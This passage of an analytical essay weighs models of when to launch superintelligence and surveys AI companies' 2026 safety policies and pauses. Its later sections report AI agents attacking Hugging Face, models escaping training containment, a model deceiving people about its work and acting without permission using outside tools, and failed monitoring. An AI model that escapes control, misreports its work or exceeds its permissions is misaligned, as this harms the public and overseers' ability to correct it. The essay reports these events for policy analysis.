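This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but it is still a guess about medicine that doesn't exist yet. According to *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones also found that longevity is decisive. In his model, longer lives might justify a risk of extinction even though infinite wealth might not.

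The model also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would therefore pass the test, though hardly anyone would accept it. The comparison with surgery has a similar weakness, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused.

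### Why the speed of safety progress matters most

Bostrom's next model allows humanity to wait while safety research reduces the risk. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch (2.5 percent, or one in 40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (one in 1,400). The chance that a launch would kill everyone falls by the same proportion every year. If *r* is the continuous rate of that fall, his formula can be rearranged to show that the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

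(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The starting risk does not appear in this expression and affects only how long the risk takes to reach the threshold. The table gives that threshold and some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
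| None | 97% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If the risk halves every year, a world that starts at 99 percent risk should wait only a year longer than one that starts at 50 percent. If safety research barely reduces the risk, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extremely high, because people die in the meantime. A world should wait longest when research makes steady but slow progress.

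Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care less about benefits the further off they are, centuries of extra life are worth less and the best launch date moves later. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, the best date moves earlier. He also tries a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This also favours waiting.

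These refinements make little difference when safety research is fast. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year, the best wait is between 3.2 and 3.9 years in every version of the model. But if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero in the basic model and 29 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises to 4.4 years if people then value extra years less. The model therefore gives very little guidance if progress is slow, and nobody has measured how fast the real risk is falling or shown that it is falling at all.

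### Pausing late

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. They could then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with the research. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow. The best pause between building the system and deploying it widely usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

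He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, hurrying to build the system is even worthwhile, because the productive research can start sooner. He also replaces the fixed launch date with a testing policy, under which developers launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it fails. Such tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

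Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom considers. Häggström's description is only partly right, because Bostrom also wants a pause before deployment and denies that his models imply any particular policy. But a company could easily follow Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and forget the pause.

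A late pause may also be harder to arrange. Dickens (2026) argues this in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, which responds to people who want to wait for human-level AI before pausing. This seems likely, because AI companies would have more revenue to lose by then, and a government that thought superintelligence was only months away would be more afraid of letting a rival build it first.

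Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, since this requires no enforcement. But current leads are shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his models, so to pause that long, the developer would need its rivals to pause too.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could power enough computers to run an enormous number of human minds, and that each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives.

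Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety mattered far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he thought that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The two papers are consistent because they answer different moral questions. In 2003, Bostrom already recognised that someone who cares only about people now alive has a stronger reason to want speed, since those people must live long enough to benefit. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would affect the best date overall. He had planned to analyse how timing affects existential risk, but left this for later work.

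The 10 million years is also not a realistic waiting time, because it leaves out the other risks humanity would face in the meantime. If other existential risks add up to 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, this danger limits the delay far more than the loss of unused stars does.

### Carlsmith's lower figures

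Carlsmith accepts the basic structure of Bostrom's argument but thinks it supports a longer delay. Ignoring future people when the whole future is at risk seems to him "a morally glaring omission". He also doubts that Bostrom's models describe what living people want. If they did, most of us should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and we aren't.

Carlsmith's most important disagreement with Bostrom is about the death rate. He thinks Bostrom's annual rate of 2.5 percent is too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. For a short delay, Carlsmith is right. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, while a rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million.

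The two rates differ because the world's population is young. Most people alive today have a low risk of dying this year and a much higher one decades from now. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. A constant rate of 0.75 percent would put too few deaths in later decades, and the average person would live another 133 years. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years, but it becomes less accurate as the delay lengthens and today's population ages.

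For existential risks other than AI, Carlsmith uses 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent a century, rounded up from Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

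The same reasoning counts against some advocates of restraint. Carlsmith criticises people who would delay superintelligence to avoid a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast that risk is falling, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. Once the remaining AI risk falls more slowly than other dangers accumulate, further delay makes humanity less safe.

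### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity is 20 percent now and falls by a fifth each year. It falls by 4 percentage points in the first year, 3.2 in the second, 2.6 in the third and 2.0 in the fourth. As a first approximation, another year of waiting is worthwhile if AI risk falls by more than that year's background risk.

With a population of 8 billion, the first year of delay prevents an expected 320 million deaths from AI, while about 60 million people die of other causes. By the ninth year, the expected benefit has dropped to 54 million lives, fewer than the number lost to other causes, so the delay is no longer worthwhile. The table shows how the worthwhile length of delay changes with the background risk.

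| Whose interests count | Background risk per year | Years to wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 3 | 10.2% |
| People alive today, with Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 8 | 3.4% |
| Today's people and the future, weighted equally | 0.475% | 10 | 2.1% |
| Humanity's survival only | 0.1% | 17 | 0.5% |

The third row is a compromise between the two moral views, in which the entire future after today's people is worth as much as all their lives combined. Extinction is then twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, so ordinary deaths count for half as much in the comparison. Half of 0.75 percent, plus the existential risk of 0.1 percent, makes 0.475 percent. A person can therefore favour a delay of a decade without accepting Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives, next to which eight billion people hardly matter.

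All these answers depend on how fast AI risk falls. If the risk fell by a twentieth each year instead of a fifth, it would drop by only 1 percentage point in the first year. Launching immediately would then be best with Bostrom's death rate. The best wait would be 6 years with Carlsmith's rate, and 45 years for someone concerned only with humanity's survival. Moral disagreements therefore matter most when safety research is slow.

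The approximation leaves out the fact that some of the people who die during a delay would have died in a failed launch anyway, and that people still have some risk of dying after a successful one. Bostrom's full formula includes both and gives 3.2 years instead of 3 for the first row. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait to 3.7 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 1.5 years.

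It also assumes that the risk keeps falling by a fifth however long the delay lasts. If researchers solved the easy problems first, the risk would fall more slowly in later years. If they had to study more capable systems to make progress, a complete halt might do little to reduce the risk even at the start. A 17-year wait is useful only if the limit can hold that long, and Carlsmith's estimate of how well governments can control compute makes that doubtful.

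### Who pays for waiting

An average death rate hides large differences between people. An 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying this year would lose by waiting for a 4-point reduction in AI risk. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is less than 0.1 percent, could gain from waiting more than a decade. Bostrom points out that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong.

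Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour speed. This is a serious point, since the people who call for delay are often healthy and fairly comfortable. But someone in a poor country might reasonably doubt that the first people to control a superintelligence would share its benefits. If only the rich received the new medicine for the first few decades, an early launch would do much less for the worst-off than he assumes.

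Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that extra years have little value. On this view, an early launch puts the young at risk for benefits that don't matter much to the old. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unappealing now because old age usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom wanted to live even in poor health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

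Medical advances made without superintelligence could also reduce the number of people who die during a delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, because most people alive today would live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. That omission matters because his main argument against delay is that people die of old age, especially since ordinary medical research and narrower AI systems could both continue during a pause.

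Temporary delays could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from a few more years of safety work, they may never decide to launch. He thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent this, but a single international authority might postpone the launch indefinitely. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that any limit would hold well enough for that to happen.

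### Does AI reduce other dangers?

For someone concerned with humanity's survival, the harm from delay depends on how much superintelligence would reduce other existential risks. Bostrom expects it could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and McGinnis hoped for similar protection from friendly AI. In *AI acceleration*, the writer James Pethokoukis argues more generally for speed, drawing on Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model of growth and existential risk.

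Their first argument is that faster progress shortens the time humanity spends in danger. Pethokoukis gives the example of a technology that takes 10 steps to make safe. A society that completes them in five years is in danger for a quarter as long as one that takes 20. Their second argument is that societies spend more on safety as growth makes them richer. Existential risk might therefore rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when countries industrialise.

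The first argument works for risks that accumulate with time. If the danger is 1 percent a year, the total is about 18 percent over 20 years and 5 percent over five. But much of the danger from AI comes from each step in its development. If every step carries a 1 percent risk, 10 steps carry about 10 percent, however fast they are taken. If hurrying doubles the risk of each step, the total rises to about 18 percent. So the argument supports getting through a dangerous period quickly, but not rushing the steps that make it dangerous.

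The second argument is also weaker for AI than for pollution. A rich society can afford more safety research, but a company in a race may not fund it. A pause of a few years would make little difference to how rich the world eventually becomes, unless AI is about to speed up growth dramatically. In that case, the systems driving the growth might be the dangerous ones.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies too. That would be a strong objection to banning AI altogether, but a much weaker one to limiting the training of more capable general systems, since people could keep using existing AI, including to develop medicines and vaccines.

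AI can also increase other dangers. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe plausibly rises as AI gives more people the necessary skills, and defences may not improve fast enough. Bostrom also lists drones, political instability and war between great powers. If death rates change suddenly as developers approach superintelligence, he expects that they would be more likely to rise than fall.

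If the world became more dangerous during a pause, long delays would be harder to justify. In the worked example, someone concerned only with humanity's survival would wait 12 years instead of 17 if the background existential risk rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and 7 years if it rose to 1 percent. Bostrom takes this as a reason to keep a late pause short. Carlsmith notes that it is also a reason to pause earlier, before AI has made other catastrophes easier to cause.

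Superintelligence might not remove these dangers quickly, either. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the years after a successful launch were still risky. If superintelligence removed only half the background existential risk, delay would do half as much harm, and the wait in the example would lengthen from 17 years to 20.

### Would progress pile up during a pause?

Rohin Shah raises a different kind of objection to delay. He worries about an overhang and the sudden jump that could follow a pause. Bostrom includes this among the ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control it.

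AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it. Developers must also be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit, not just carry on at their old speed.

Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, and companies stop training larger models for the next four years. If they then resume at the old speed, dangerous AI arrives after nine years. If they catch up completely within a year, it arrives after five, as it would have without the pause. Society then has only one year to adapt to changes that would otherwise have been spread over five. If companies quickly make up half the lost progress, dangerous AI arrives after about seven years, so the four-year pause delays it by about two.

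Complete catch-up after a pause is unlikely, because developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next. For example, according to AI Impacts, a company would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ operations if it had done one a tenth as large the year before. AI progress also brings in money, attracts researchers and produces tools that speed up research, and a pause would reduce all of these. But some catch-up is likely if chip factories keep running, since the chips would be ready to use when the limit ended.

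Defenders of the overhang argument can reply that late progress is the most dangerous and that safety researchers learn most from the latest models, so a jump would remove the most useful period for safety work. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that this argument requires some idea of where dangerous capabilities begin, a jump big enough to make up for the pause, and lessons from safer models that still apply to dangerous ones.

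In the worked example, a three-year delay reduces AI risk from 20 percent to 10.2 percent, while about 2 percent of people die from other causes at Carlsmith's rate. A sudden jump caused by an overhang would have to raise the remaining AI risk by more than three-quarters, to about 18 percent, to cancel the benefit for people alive today. At Bostrom's death rate, an increase of about a third would be enough. A jump that compressed several years of progress into a few months might plausibly raise the risk that much.

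Governments can reduce this danger by deciding in advance how a limit will end. AI Impacts warns that a court might strike a limit down, a new government might repeal it, or a rival's breakthrough might frighten a country into abandoning it. A ceiling that rises gradually lets less unused progress build up than one that stays fixed and then disappears. Governments could also limit the compute that companies use for research, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes, so that methods improve more slowly too. Taxing compute or slowing chip production creates a much smaller overhang, because fewer chips are available when the limit ends.

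## What have AI companies that accept the argument done?

Several leading AI companies exist because their founders feared AI and decided to build it before someone less careful did. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

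In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. That would end a race, but only if one company admitted that another was ahead and careful.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left and cofounded Anthropic in 2021. According to Lawfare, he feared that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to others. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023.

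People who accept the argument have started at least three competing companies, partly because they distrusted whoever was ahead. Their distrust may have been justified, but every new competitor makes it harder for any company to build a long lead and use it for safety work. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding teams usually increases the danger.

### The race to the top

Amodei's second justification is what he calls the "race to the top", which aims to get rivals to behave better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes this from finishing a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can copy, and its reputation attracts people who want to work somewhere responsible. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned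 down. He says that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The two justifications could fail for different reasons. The calculated bet fails if Anthropic is no better than its rivals at preventing a catastrophe. The race to the top could fail even if Anthropic is much better, because rivals might copy only the easy practices, or Anthropic might do more harm by speeding up the race than good by setting an example. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

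Some evidence suggests that other companies copied Anthropic's safety policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

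Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but calls Anthropic's idea of the top "still woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that this is a poor trade. He also notes Amodei's admission that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

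### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. The table gives the main terms.

| Policy | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind. It could loosen this in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless project by a rogue state. |
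| Anthropic's policy, version 2 | October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause. It will delay development if it considers itself the leader and thinks there is a significant risk of catastrophe. |

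OpenAI said that before using its exception, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In version 2, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. These conditions are sensible, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

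The reasoning behind the exceptions is that a second dangerous system adds little risk once a rival has released the first. This resembles the excuse of Glover's bandits, who each took one baked bean from every bowl. Each company might add only a little risk, but several could reason the same way, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy follows the logic of burning a lead. The leading company can delay the whole frontier by slowing down, but a company that is behind achieves little by doing so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The weakness is that a company has to decide that it is the leader. When several are nearly level, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in November 2026, each can reasonably think that it isn't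 the leader, or that its lead is too small to let it slow down.

Companies have also changed their rules for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next level of security withstand sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model that needed that level.

### Two letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but no leading company paused.

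In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Safety researchers have much more to work with now. But the letter also called for auditors and new regulators, which take years to set up regardless of what models can do. Companies and governments were still arguing about both in late 2026.

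The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 2026 came from the companies' employees. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate halt, and Amodei used the letter's phrase for his own plan. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that "no one knows what that means". He writes that endorsing the idea of pacing the frontier is easy, but defending any particular mechanism is much harder. The vagueness probably helped people with very different plans support the idea.

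### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI slowed down before Amodei's essay appeared. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, attributed the decision to its models' attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. 杨 explains in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that this level calls for safeguards during development, not only at release.

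OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for succeeding at tasks, for the latest model it planned to deploy. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that some of the work had since resumed. The largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Altman still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later releases.

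The pause gave OpenAI time to fix a failure in its monitoring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company already had tools for detecting what its models were trying to do, but had not used them in the test that led to the attack because it underestimated the model. Researchers took about a week to discover what had happened. OpenAI then extended monitoring to training, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity.

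This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it covers. Scott Alexander's estimate that safety rules would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training now looks low for a company that monitors its models this closely. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's 20 percent doesn't apply to all the compute it uses for training.

Some Chinese internet users doubted OpenAI's explanation, 刘 reports, because nobody outside the company could check whether it had met its own safety conditions. They also said that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's had exceeded $11.5 billion. That pressure gave OpenAI a good reason not to stop, which makes its explanation more believable, but it also gave the company a reason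 to want an excuse for a disappointing model.

The August measures didn't prevent further escapes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI paused training again in September and linked the pause to another model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done,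 and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

Cancelling a nearly finished product is a real sacrifice, and good evidence that a company in a close race can act on a bad safety result. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only about seven weeks later. This model seldom cheated in Gray Swan's tests, so the extra time may have helped, although cheating on tasks isn't quite the fault that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. OpenAI also held back only a release, and kept working on more capable models in the meantime.

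### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. This recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He writes that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

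His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
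3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. But the only step Anthropic could take alone would not slow the company much. The second step would slow everyone, but some forms of it need government support because they are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

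Anthropic has also argued against a pause by a single company. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports its explanation that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider public deliberation. This repeats the selection argument, and it gives a careful leader a reason to wait for everyone else. Downes also doubts that Amodei's measures address the danger he describes. Evaluators might notice that a group of agents was misbehaving, but they could not stop it unless someone at the company acted on their findings.

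*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Three rivals who say publicly that they want to slow down together look like players in a stag hunt, but so far each has mostly endorsed limits that would also bind the other two.

Two criticisms concern the countries outside Amodei's coalition. The Toda Peace Institute agrees with him about the scale of the danger but thinks a group of democracies is too narrow to set the rules. It wants a United Nations process on verification, and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. In China, the experts quoted by the Global Times treated American calls for a slowdown as another form of containment. Amodei's plan gives them some grounds for this, because it offers safety cooperation while keeping controls on chip exports.

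One small part of the third step has begun. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

### The White House Accord

President Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His answer to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

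1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the auditors.

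Companies have long used similar layers to control financial risk. Such layers would probably have helped OpenAI, which had a monitoring tool but didn't use it in the test that went wrong. The Accord also covers xAI and Meta, which scored much worse than Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. It therefore avoids the usual problem of slowing only careful companies, at least among the American companies that signed.

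However, the Accord creates no legal requirements, and the four layers include no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. In June, Amodei had asked the government to go much further by requiring tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

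Meanwhile, the companies were raising money to go faster. Basu recounts that Anthropic, in its leaked share-sale prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models broke into outside systems.

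### November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These releases didn't break any promise, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. But they show that the public could see little sign of a slowdown two months after he called for one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record on November 19, raising $81 billion.

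Five days later Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought training should stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that holds back a release can still use the model to build a more dangerous successor.

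Amodei's second essay, on November 30, addressed that problem directly. He proposed five principles for American law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or the training or internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
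- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- The law would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

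He wants these rules to be a minimum that individual states can exceed. He also argues, according to Mowshowitz, that a company that obeys them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. This counts against the common suspicion that AI companies ask for federal regulation to escape state laws and lawsuits.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had voluntarily paused some model launches and begun working with embedded evaluators. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

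Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the start moved from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay.

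### How much time did these steps gain?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to measure what Anthropic might lose to a competitor, but it is little help in estimating how much later dangerous AI will arrive.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of the six-week delay with a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. In the model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or roughly 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime and pretraining can use better methods when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

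The waiting periods do more, because they slow the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. These are his median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

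The figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer waiting period generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The waiting period he would put into law would add less than six months, and the one Anthropic has adopted adds about one month. His fifth principle would have to provide most of the remaining time.

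The steps have some value even though the numbers are small. A company that has practised waiting for 14 days knows what it loses by waiting and how staff try to get around the wait, so it could probably manage a 60-day wait more easily. Six weeks spent securing model weights could also prevent a theft that would wipe out the American lead, even if the work hardly delays anything.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

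Even so, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The first reason is the racing argument, although Amodei has said that by "race to the top" he means something else. It is a strong objection to a long American pause that China doesn't join, but it is much weaker against a short pause, since China is about six months behind, or against a mutual pause. The strength of the second reason depends on how fast safety research is reducing the risk, as in Bostrom's models. The third reason is the most important to Amodei's case, and he supports it mainly by saying that the danger depends on choices developers can make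 well or badly. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Better choices can surely reduce the risk, but it doesn't follow that they can make it "very small", as Amodei claims, within the time available.

Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far too short for researchers to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, which he expects to take many years. He therefore thinks the United States would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei agree about the danger of losing to China. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and no company has evidence that could settle that question.

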